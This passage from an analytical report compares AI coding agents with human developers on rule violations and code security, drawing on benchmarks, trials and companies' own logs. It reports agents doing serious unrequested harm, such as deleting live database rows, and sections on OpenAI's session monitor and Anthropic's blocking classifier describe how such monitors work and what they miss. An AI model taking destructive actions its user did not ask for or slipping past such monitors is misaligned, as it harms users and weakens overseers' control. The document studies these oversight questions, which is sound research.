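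Researchers could get a partial human baseline with little effort. SWE-CC's tasks come from bugs that people have already fixed, and 684 of its 823 programs need only the final files or the commit message, so researchers could run those programs on the human fixes. The comparison would be unfair to the developers, though, because the bugs come from a benchmark published in 2024 and the rules from documentation that the team read in August 2026. Some of the fixes may break rules that were introduced after they were written.

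New experiments could avoid this problem by giving people and agents the same documents, with the same wording and reminders. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of workplace decisions, shows that this is feasible on a large scale. Seven crowdworkers judged each of 1,200 scenarios, using the same instructions as the models, and chose whether to comply, deviate or escalate. Choosing among three options is easier than remembering a rule halfway through a programming task, so a coding study would have to observe real work. It should study newcomers and regular contributors separately, because an agent that has never seen a project is more like a newcomer than a regular contributor.

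People would also have to work in an environment that logs their commands and the files they open, as the benchmarks do for agents. Otherwise, half of the violations that SWE-CC found in agents' runs would have no human counterpart in the data. Duma and colleagues found that agents and people get different kinds of review, so reviewers' comments can't replace the missing logs. However, people who know they are being recorded may follow rules more carefully than usual.

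Such a study need not be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 65% compliance, it would need about 370 independent verdicts per group. A SWE-CC run yields around 20, but verdicts from the same run tend to be correlated, because someone who never opens the guidelines will break several rules at once. If that correlation is a modest 0.1, each group would need to complete roughly 50 tasks, and more if each person did several.

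## Companies' own logs of agent misconduct

Companies can log their agents' real work as fully as benchmarks record set tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures from such logs in 2026, but neither counted what people do when they work without an agent, so the figures have no human baseline.

### OpenAI's 1,000 alerts

OpenAI uses a language model to monitor the coding agents its staff use, according to Tarre (2026), *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The model reads each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning and commands, and checks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules. It assigns suspicious sessions a severity level and sends them to people for review. Over five months it read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, many because staff were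 deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level.

If "tens of millions" means 30 million, that is one alert per 30,000 sessions, or about 0.003%. This isn't a violation rate, because the 1,000 alerts include staged tests and Tarre doesn't report how many of the others were real violations. The alerts also presumably exclude milder breaches, which would get a lower severity level. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real work.

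The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported on their own, which is a partial check on missed cases. But conspicuous misbehaviour is probably easiest for both employees and the monitor to find, so the overlap is weak evidence about subtler cases. If employees made only ten reports, a monitor that found all ten could still be missing up to 31% of cases like those reported.

Sessions are a poor denominator too. A session can be anything from a single question to a day's work, and in many sessions the agent has no chance to break an important rule. The rate among sessions where the agent had access to sensitive systems could be much higher than 0.003%.

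In *The Cybersecurity Costs of Employee Stress*, Posey and Shoss (2022) asked more than 330 remote employees in various industries to report over ten workdays whether they had followed their employers' security policies. Two-thirds admitted at least one failure, and on average, employees failed to comply about once in every 20 job tasks. Taken at face value, this 5% rate is about 1,500 times that of OpenAI's agents. But the employees counted any failure they knew of, however small, while OpenAI's figure covers only alerts of at least moderate severity. The employee rate is also per job task, while OpenAI's is per session.

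### Violations that leave no record

The survey is more useful as evidence of how much a company's records can leave out. In 85% of cases where employees knowingly broke a rule, they did so to get their work done, to obtain something they needed or to help a colleague. A person who lends a colleague a password or skips a check to meet a deadline may leave no record for a security team to find. An agent's commands, by contrast, are logged as it works, and OpenAI's monitor covers 99.9% of the company's internal agent traffic.

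If a company detects a much larger share of violations by agents than by staff, its logs could show a higher violation rate for agents even when agents break the rules less often. For example, if staff break a policy in 5% of tasks and the company records 2% of those violations, the recorded rate for staff will be 0.1%. If agents break the policy in 0.5% of tasks and the monitor catches 90% of those violations, their recorded rate will be 0.45%, although they are a tenth as likely as staff to break it.

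Nobody has measured how likely developers are to be caught breaking rules. Posey and Shoss studied employees in general, during the pandemic, when many had to work from home. Their figures also leave out violations that people didn't notice or didn't want to admit, so the true rate in their sample was probably higher.

A company could record its developers as closely as its agents, but the monitoring might lead some developers to break more rules, even if it makes others more careful. In the survey, employees knowingly broke more rules on stressful days, and one source of stress was feeling constantly monitored because of security procedures.

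### Anthropic's comparison of approval methods

Claude Code can ask its user to approve individual actions, or it can run in auto mode, where an automated check blocks actions it classifies as too dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two modes using sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The model rated 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

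An agent did the work in both groups, so the data compare two ways of supervising agents. They do not show how often a developer working alone would have done similar damage.

Even as a comparison of supervision, it covers only flagged sessions. To get a rate for all sessions, one also needs to know how many the safety systems flagged:

share of all sessions flagged and harmful = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

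Anthropic gives only the second of these shares. The flag rates in this table are invented.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm (published) | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Sessions flagged (invented) | 1% | 5% |
| All sessions flagged and harmful | 0.063% | 0.12% |

With these flag rates, auto mode has almost twice as many harmful sessions as manual approval, although the harmful share of its flagged sessions is less than half as large. Auto mode has more harmful sessions whenever the safety systems flag its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 ÷ 2.4). Below that ratio, manual approval has more.

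The published gap could also appear if the two methods were equally safe. For example, each method might have 10,000 sessions, six of them harmful and all six flagged. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be harmful, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The extra false alarms would make auto mode look safer. This could happen because auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the systems more chances to raise a false alarm.

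The gap held at every severity level that Anthropic tested, but the problem remains because every level uses the same set of flagged sessions as its denominator. The figures also leave out any harm in sessions that the systems failed to flag. Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions would help estimate that harm, as random sampling would in code review.

### Who chose auto mode, and who graded the sessions

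Auto mode was optional in May and June, so the two groups probably had different users. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study from February 2026 found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often. That study covered an earlier setting, but auto mode may have attracted experienced users too. Experienced users might avoid accidents that beginners would cause, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. They might also give the agent more ambitious and riskier work, which would make it look less safe. The sample also includes only accounts that agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and companies with sensitive code may be less likely to agree.

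Some sessions labeled "manually approved" may have had little manual review. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had saved a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear. Most of the commands were probably harmless, but the manual group's record includes actions that nobody examined closely.

The grading model could also have made mistakes. If it wrongly found serious harm in 2% of the harmless sessions in both groups and missed no harmful ones, the true shares would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a larger gap than the published one. If it made more mistakes in one group than in the other, it could have exaggerated the gap. Anthropic does not report the number of sessions or any comparison between the model's grades and those of human reviewers. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the gap with 1,000 sessions in each group,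 but a plausible one with 200 in each, when the counts would be about 13 and 5.

A separate experiment avoids most of these problems. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Because both were tested on the same commands, neither user choice nor flagging can explain the difference.

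The testers let through about eight times as many of the dangerous commands as auto mode did, compared with a ratio of 2.6 in the flagged sessions. The ratio may be higher in the experiment because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The experiment measures how well people check an agent's commands, not how often they would run dangerous commands of their own.

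### How road-safety researchers handle unreported crashes

Researchers who compare driverless cars with human drivers have the same recording problem, and they have worked on it for longer. US companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to the federal government, and until June 2025 the rules covered even very minor contact. Data on human drivers mostly come from police reports. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers.)

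One solution is to remove the crashes that a person would not have reported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

Only Waymo published enough mileage data for a comparison with human drivers. Its cars had 372 of these crashes while driving without a human driver, and the researchers kept 64 after filtering. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for people in the same areas. Without the filter, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4, or 83% higher than the human rate.

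The ranking therefore depends on a subjective judgement, but that judgement would have to be badly wrong to reverse it. For the two rates to be equal, a person would have to have reported about 203 of the 372 crashes, more than three times the 64 that the researchers kept. Their own check suggests a smaller error. Company reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers had judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 68% of the "yes" group. If those shares also hold for Waymo's driverless crashes, the police were involved in about 83 of them. Using 83 instead of 64 would put Waymo's rate 59% below the human rate.

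*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) tested five definitions of which driverless-car crashes are comparable to police-reported crashes. Of 828 crashes from several companies, between 12% and 36% qualified, depending on the definition. One definition counted a crash as serious if a vehicle was towed away. But operators tow driverless cars that can't resume driving by themselves, even after slight damage. In a larger set of crashes, only the driverless car needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle did in 159. A company that automatically opens an incident report whenever a coding agent fails would bias its own records in a similar way.

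Jang also used a language model to read the crash reports, much as Anthropic used one to grade agent sessions. Structured data identified 26 crashes in which the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. The operators had written the accounts, and the model tended to follow their version of events. A model that grades an agent's session could make the same mistake if it relies on the agent's description of what it did.

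### Raising the human count

The other solution is to keep the driverless count as it is and divide the recorded human rate by the estimated share of crashes that people report. Waymo does this in its published comparison for crashes with any injury, assuming that 32% of such crashes by human drivers go unreported. Its figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. The row without the adjustment is calculated from these figures.

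| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | People | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, adjusted | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Any injury, not adjusted | 0.67 | 2.56 | 74% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo would have an advantage even without the adjustment, which adds eight percentage points. The gap is just as large for airbag crashes, which Waymo doesn't adjust because nobody has estimated how many go unreported.

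Researchers disagree about how far to trust such corrections. Teoh and colleagues call the approach reasonable but note that it assumes people's unreported crashes resemble the minor ones that companies have to report. Waymo cautions that the 32% is a national estimate and may not fit the cities where it operates. An earlier dispute concerned Cruise, a driverless-car company that has since closed. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) argues that choices in Cruise's benchmark for human ride-hail drivers made those drivers' crash rate look too high.

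Crash reporting can differ greatly from place to place. In release notes, Waymo (2025) said that it had stopped showing police-reported crashes on its website and that California's police data systematically miss crashes that only damage property. Consistent with this, Teoh and colleagues found that injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco and 29% in Phoenix, although Arizona's lower damage threshold for reporting may explain part of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 35% below the human rate for all crashes but 76% below it for injury crashes. The gap for injury crashes is also larger partly because about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that the researchers kept had nobody inside to be hurt.

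Some critics object more generally to comparing Waymo with human drivers. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), the engineering professor Henry Liu says that Waymo controls which data it shares and has mostly driven on slower urban streets. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses his objections. IIHS did its own analysis and excluded motorways for both groups, but it still relied on Waymo for the company's mileage. Nearly half of the remaining Waymo crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Correcting for unreported crashes does not remove this difference, which is the driving equivalent of task selection.

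### Applying the same corrections to agent logs

A company could apply either correction to its own records, by removing agent violations that nobody would have reported if a person had committed them or by raising the human count to allow for unrecorded violations. Raising the human count is harder for software than for driving, because the estimate of unreported crashes draws on insurance data and a national phone survey, and developers' unrecorded violations have no comparable source.

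A company can still calculate how many human violations would have to be missing to change its conclusion. Suppose its logs show 60 violations per 10,000 tasks for agents and 20 for people, and that the agents' count is complete. The true rates would be equal if

share of human violations unrecorded = 1 − 20 ÷ 60 = 67%

If more than two-thirds of human violations go unrecorded, people have a higher violation rate than agents. A gap that large in the records is easy to believe for shared passwords and skipped checks, which often leave no trace. It is much less likely for events such as the deletion of a live database, which people would notice whether a person or an agent caused it.

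## The same programming task given to people and to models

Correcting a company's logs requires assumptions about work that nobody recorded. A researcher can avoid these assumptions by giving people and AI models the same programming task and testing every solution the same way, so that neither group gets easier work or closer inspection.

This method loses some realism. The task usually comes with a written specification and allows one attempt. Developers can't draw on years of experience with the project, agents don't get corrections from a user halfway through, and nobody reviews the result. The researcher's choice of tasks can also largely determine the failure rate.

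### Security tests without human participants

In the best-known early test, Pearce and colleagues prompted GitHub Copilot in 2021 with 89 scenarios built around dangerous kinds of weakness. Copilot at the time only suggested code as a developer typed, and the test included no human programmers. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot generated were vulnerable, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026).

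Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, runs a similar test on new models. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks in which a model completes a function from a comment. Every function has a secure and an insecure solution, and the prompt doesn't mention security. The tasks cover four programming languages and four kinds of flaw in equal numbers, and Veracode checks the results with its own scanner. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), which Veracode published in July, gives an average pass rate of 56%; the other 44% of solutions had a known flaw. In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62%.

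Two other tests also check that the code works, because a function that does nothing has no security flaws. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, tested four models on 200 tasks, with funding from Checkmarx, which also sells security tools. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks, from filling in a function to rebuilding part of a project. Hidden tests then ran each program and attacked it. The table gives the results of both. Kabanov's are taken from *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026).

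| Test | Models | Working code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 (best of 11) | Not tested | 68% |
| | Qwen3.7-max (lowest) | Not tested | 50% |
| Veracode, October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol (best of 18) | Not tested | 73% |
| Kabanov, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83–95% | 24–36% |
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (best of six) | 73.6–91.3% for all six | 25.1% |
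| | The other five | | 16.4–24.7% |

For the tests by Kabanov and by Wu and colleagues, the last column counts only code that both works and is secure. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* instead presents the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code. If that is right, the share of all tasks could be as low as 20%.

Veracode calls the 73% a record, up from a previous high of 68%, but its spring update had already credited OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models with 70% to 72%. If the October edition kept the 80 tasks, a score of 73% is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 62% to 81%, so these differences are too small to rank the models. Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that part of the rise in the average may come from stronger models joining the list, since Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October.

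### How the choice of tasks sets the rate

In the two July tests, GPT-5.5 wrote secure code in 68% of Veracode's tasks but in at most 36% of Kabanov's. Code that didn't work accounts for some of the difference, though at most 17 percentage points. The rest must come from the tasks and the way each test detects flaws.

Pass rates in Veracode's tests depended heavily on which flaw a task tested for. In October, according to Vonk, models passed 87.4% of the tasks on weak cryptography and 83.7% of those on SQL injection, which exploits unsafe database queries. They passed only 18% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, in which untrusted text ends up in a web page as code, and 12.6% of those on log injection, in which unfiltered input reaches a log file. The same models would have had a pass rate of about 86% on a test of only the first two flaws and about 15% on a test of only the last two.

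These four rates average 50.4%, below the published 62%. Vonk suggests that the categories may contain different numbers of tasks. That would be a change of design, since the spring edition had 20 tasks for each kind of flaw. The spring edition also had the same mismatch, as the four kinds averaged 49% and the headline rate was 55%. Veracode may have calculated the averages and the breakdowns from different sets of models.

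All 80 tasks also give the model a chance to introduce a security flaw, which most everyday programming does not. If one in 20 of a company's tasks were like this, and models failed 38% of those, they would introduce such a flaw in about 1.9% of all tasks. A failure rate near 40% on a security benchmark is therefore compatible with Kraishan's finding of smells in 2.9% of agents' pull requests.

Nobody has published results for developers on Veracode's tasks, so we don't know how people would do. They might fail 20% of the tasks or 60%. Without a human figure, readers who see headlines about 44% of AI code being insecure may compare it with flawless human code. Veracode acknowledged in its first report that tracing data through a program, which the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks require, is "difficult even for humans".

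### Tasks chosen because people had failed

Some tests compare a model's code with code that a person had already written for the same purpose. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2023), Asare, Nagappan and Asokan took places in C and C++ projects where developers had introduced a vulnerability and had Copilot write the code again. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable version about 33% of the time and the later, corrected version about 25% of the time. This doesn't show that Copilot is safer than human developers, because the researchers selected only cases where the developers had failed.

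SusVibes, a benchmark that Kabanov reused in his study, has the same feature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built it from more than 20,000 commits in which developers had repaired a security flaw. The procedure was as follows:

1. Find a commit that fixed a vulnerability and go back to the version before it.
2. Delete the vulnerable feature from that version, and have an AI agent write a request for it that doesn't mention security.
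3. Use the project's own tests, including those that came with the repair, to check whether a new version works and is secure.
4. Keep the task only if the original human version works but fails the security tests, and the repaired version passes both.

This left 186 tasks in Python projects. Because of how the tasks were constructed, the developers who wrote the original code score 0% on security and those who repaired it score 100%, so neither figure measures how often people make mistakes.

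The agents' results lie between the two. SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code in 57.0% of tasks and code that was both working and secure in 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. In one task, the agent had to write a password check for Django. Its version returned immediately in some cases, and an attacker could use the difference in response time to find out which usernames existed. The Django developer's original code, which the task replaced, had also failed the security tests.

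An invented example shows what this kind of selection does. Here people and a model are equally skilled and make their mistakes independently.

| Tasks | Number | Chance of a flaw, for either | People's flawed solutions | Model's flaws on those same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 60% | 120 | 72 |
| Easy | 800 | 5% | 40 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 16% | 160 | 74 |

A benchmark built from the 160 human failures would contain mostly hard tasks. The model would fail 74 of them, or 46%, although its failure rate on the full set is 16%, the same as people's ordinary rate. It would wrongly look almost three times as bad as people if its 46% were compared with their ordinary rate, and wrongly look more than twice as good if compared with the original programmers, who failed all 160.

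A fair comparison would use a second group of developers who had never seen the tasks. In this example, they would also fail 46% of them. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Kabanov recruited such a group, so we can't conclude from a 79% failure rate on SusVibes that agents write less secure code than people.

This problem is worse in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Its 150 scenarios also come from real vulnerabilities, and here too the original code must fail the security tests. For the scenarios based on public vulnerabilities, the team ranked candidates by the size of the fix and of the project, then chose the hardest in each language. Agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on a policy the specification left out. The projects' own developers may have known the policy, but their code had also failed the security tests.

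Public disclosure of a vulnerability could also affect the comparison, because a model may have seen the flaw and its repair during training, which the original author could not have done. Lagonsin reports that models reproduced even flaws that were public before training, so this advantage was not decisive.

### Human and AI versions of the same function

Improta and colleagues avoided selecting on failure by collecting human code regardless of whether it had flaws. They took functions from about 34,000 public repositories and gave each function's docstring, the short description that programmers write at the top, to three AI assistants: OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. This produced 285,000 sets of human and AI versions in Python, 222,000 in Java and 280,000 in C. They then used the scanner Semgrep to search all of the code for known patterns of weakness.

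The AI versions had more security findings than the human versions in Python and Java, and more severe ones. In C, the human versions had more of the high-severity findings, which involve memory-handling errors. Python and Java manage memory automatically, so the result depends on the language even when the task, models and scanner stay the same.

The AI versions were about half as long as the human ones in Python, Java and C, so length can't explain why they had more findings in Python and Java. In C, shorter functions offer fewer opportunities to mishandle memory, so the AI's apparent advantage may come partly from writing less code. Semgrep examines code without running it, so a short function that leaves out half of what the original did could pass with no findings.

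As in Wu and Gong's tests, the model lacked information that an insider would have. The developer knew the rest of the project, but the model had only the docstring, which might not mention that user input needed checking, even when the surrounding code made this obvious.

Improta and colleagues also tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks and got security findings in about a third of them. The tasks come from 27,346 that the team selected because they were especially prone to problems, so this rate shouldn't be generalized to ordinary functions, whether a model or a person writes them.

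### Reviewed code against first drafts

The AI versions were first drafts, while the human functions came from projects with very different practices. Some of the human functions had probably been through code review and years of repairs, and others through neither. Improta and colleagues describe the flaws in the human code as typical of mature code that has changed over time, which suggests that many of the functions had at least been maintained.

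*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) used more than 20,000 real issues from SWE-bench, a collection of software problems and the changes that solved them, to compare developers' fixes with those of the model Llama 3.3, working without an agent's tools. It found that the model introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities. However, maintainers had checked and merged all the developers' fixes, whereas nobody had reviewed the model's fixes before the researchers received them.

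Review could account for part of that ratio. If it removes a certain share of the flaws, the human record improves by the factor

1 ÷ (1 − share of flaws removed)

El-Emam and Laitenberger cite an average of 57% for the share of defects that review removes. If review removed the same share of vulnerabilities, the developers' first drafts would have had 2.3 times as many as their reviewed code, and the ratio of nine would shrink to about four. Review would have to remove 89% of vulnerabilities to explain the whole difference, which seems unlikely, especially as a subtle security flaw is probably harder to notice than an average defect. The model does appear to have written less secure fixes than the developers, but "nine times" overstates how much of the difference was due to who wrote the code. The ratio also comes from an older model that could not run or test its code, and may not hold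 for current agents.

A company that reviews agents' pull requests should compare agent and human code after review. To learn how often the agents and developers themselves break rules, it needs first drafts from both. Pull requests often preserve earlier commits, so researchers could scan the human code as the developer first submitted it.

### What a security instruction changes

Developers may work under security guidelines, whereas most benchmarks give the model only a request for a feature. Andročec measured how much an explicit security instruction changes the result. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, each built web applications from 100 fixed specifications. They built each application twice, once from a plain prompt and once from the same prompt with a paragraph of security requirements at the end. The requirements included hashing passwords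 with a strong algorithm, checking all user input and keeping secrets out of the code. The same set of scanners then checked all 400 applications.

The paragraph reduced the number of findings per application by about a third (ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71), and the reduction was similar for both agents. The scanners reported 6,721 findings in total, roughly 20 per application without the paragraph and 13 with it. Andročec did not confirm that anyone could exploit the reported flaws, but the same scanners examined both versions.

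Leaving the paragraph out raises the count by a factor of about 1.5, which is as large as the gap in security issues that CodeRabbit reported between AI-assisted and human pull requests. If developers know their company's security rules and agents receive no equivalent instruction, the missing instruction alone could produce a gap of that size.

The security instruction also roughly doubled the number of outside packages that the applications relied on, partly because agents added login systems to applications that had no users. The extra packages brought more high-severity warnings about known flaws, while high-severity findings in the agents' own code fell by nearly half. Whether the instruction made the applications safer therefore depends partly on whether flaws in other people's packages count against the author. Andročec's earlier pilot, which covered only twelve programs in all, missed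 this effect and found no high-severity issues in its security-prompted programs.

Instructions had much less effect on SusVibes. All agents received a general reminder to consider security, so the 11.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet is a rate with that reminder. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger prompts.

| Prompt | Working code | Working and secure code |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
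| Agent first lists the likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt names the weakness to avoid | 55.4% | 15.1% |

The increase from 11.8% to 15.1% on 186 tasks is a difference of six tasks, which chance could easily produce. Some solutions became secure, but others that had been working and secure stopped working. Kabanov found a similarly small effect. An instruction to follow security best practice added one to eight percentage points on the tasks set in real projects, according to Lagonsin.

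The result probably differs from Andročec's because the two studies counted different things. His paragraph named specific measures that scanners can easily detect in an application. A SusVibes task requires the agent to avoid one particular flaw, which may depend on how several parts of a large project interact. An agent that knows the type of flaw still has to work out where it could arise.

Extra steps helped more than extra wording in Kabanov's study. Having models describe possible attacks before writing code raised the share of working and secure solutions to 43–49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%, but took four to five times as much computation. In several cases, a model named the right defence in its plan but still wrote the vulnerable version. These results are further evidence that first drafts, whether by a person or a model, are a poor guide to code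 that has been through checks.

### The code around the task

The same request can lead to different results in different projects. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. They used 96 tasks that involved adding a new web application next to existing ones, and 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects.

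Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of web applications that were both working and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no neighbours. In the C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was an average of 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code nearby was insecure than when it was secure. When asked to review their vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases, though this after-the-fact explanation may not describe how the model actually produced the code. Warnings about existing code reduced the effect of insecure code nearby but didn't remove it.

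This is another reason for caution about benchmarks built from old vulnerabilities, which place the agent in the version of the project that contained the flaw, where similar mistakes may remain in other files. The original developers may have copied the same patterns, but Sun and colleagues tested only agents, so we don't know whether people are more or less likely to do so. Improta and colleagues' models were given only a docstring, so they could not copy the project's coding patterns, good or bad. A human baseline for an agent would have to come from developers working in the same version of the project.

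## Randomised trials of developers with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly select which developers may use AI. This tends to spread experience, carelessness and knowledge of the right library evenly across the groups. Unlike matching, it tends to balance even traits that nobody recorded. If researchers then examine everyone's code the same way, only chance or access to AI can explain a difference between the groups.

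These trials compare people who may use an AI tool with people who may not, so they do not compare agents with people. *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), a retrospective on an early trial by one of its authors, points out that people edit, reject and rewrite suggestions, so many of a model's bugs never reach the finished program. People also add bugs of their own.

### Three early trials

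The best-known result is from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). They randomly gave 33 of 47 participants, mostly students, access to Codex, an early OpenAI model (not the company's later agent of the same name). Both groups could search the internet. The table shows the share of participants in each group whose answer was fully secure. Some of these secure answers didn't do what the task asked.

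| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write out a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The AI group did worse on four of the five tasks, and its members were more likely to believe that their code was secure. But the group without AI had only 14 people, so each person's answer changes that group's rate of secure answers on a task by about seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, the odds of a secure answer with AI were about 0.53 times the odds without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 1.02 (p = 0.056). This interval would be too narrow if the analysis treated several answers from the same person as independent.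 The trial is suggestive evidence that Codex made these programmers' code less secure, but the evidence is weaker than the trial's fame implies.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, had students write 11 functions for a shopping list in C over two weeks. Half of the students got suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Three researchers, who did not know which group had written the code, then spent 66 person-hours searching it together for flaws. The team concluded that students with AI produced severe flaws at a rate at most 10% higher than students without it.

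The researchers chose that 10% in advance as a tolerance, not as an estimate of the harm. It is relative, so if students without AI made 20 severe flaws per 1,000 lines, the limit would be 22. The average rate per line was lower with AI. The test supported the 10% limit for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly missed the usual significance threshold for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

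Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, gave 25 people two problems in C, one to solve with Copilot and one without. The order and the choice of problem rotated from one participant to the next, which is not strictly random but is hard to manipulate if nobody controls the order of sign-ups. Each solution's score was the percentage of a list of possible vulnerabilities that it avoided. On the harder problem, working solutions averaged 56.7% with Copilot and 50.0% without it. On the easier one, the averages were 77.3% with Copilot and 80.9% without it.

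Neither difference was statistically significant, although people often cite this as evidence that AI helps with hard problems. Only 18 participants had a working solution to the harder problem. If they were evenly split between the groups with and without Copilot, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11 points worse with Copilot to 25 points better.

### Why the early results differ

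| Trial | AI tool | Work | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Larger Codex model, in a separate window | Short tasks in three languages, two hours in all | Fully secure answers |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Smaller Codex model, suggesting code during typing | 11 related functions in C, two weeks | Severe flaws per line |
| Asare and colleagues | Copilot, suggesting code during typing | Two problems in C, one hour each | Listed vulnerabilities avoided |

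Differences in the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. In Perry and colleagues' Python tasks, a secure answer often depended on choosing the right library or knowing about an unusual case, and the model frequently suggested an unsafe option. Sandoval and colleagues tested memory handling in C. Perry and colleagues found no clear effect of AI on their one C task either.

Which group does better can also depend on the measure. Sandoval and colleagues found 451 severe flaws in 204 compiling functions written by students with AI, and 290 in 139 written by students without it. The AI group had about 6% more severe flaws per function (2.21 versus 2.09), although it had fewer per line.

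The trials were also so small that their results may not conflict. The interval from Perry and colleagues runs from a large harm from AI to a very slight benefit, and the interval for Copilot on the harder problem runs from a clear harm to a large benefit.

Sandoval and colleagues also tested a setup closer to an agent, in which models wrote the whole shopping list program alone, retrying each function until it compiled or had failed ten times. They inspected five of the resulting programs and found 2.02 severe security flaws per compiling function, slightly fewer than the 2.09 for students without AI. Among functions that passed the basic tests, the AI-written ones had more, at 2.39 compared with 2.14. Five programs by a 2022 model aren't enough to show whether agents produce more flaws than people, but the same design would work with a current agent.

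### 159 freelancers with and without Gemini

In a larger study of a newer tool, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired developers through the freelance marketplace Upwork to complete a small web application in Python. The developers had to write the functions for registering, logging in, and adding and deleting a user's links. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. All of them had instructions to pay attention to security.

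Two researchers checked each program for five kinds of vulnerability and gave one point for each that was absent. They analysed 159 participants, 53 per group, but scored security only for the 138 whose programs worked.

| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
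| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| **Average score out of 5** | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

(Cross-site request forgery makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user did not intend.)

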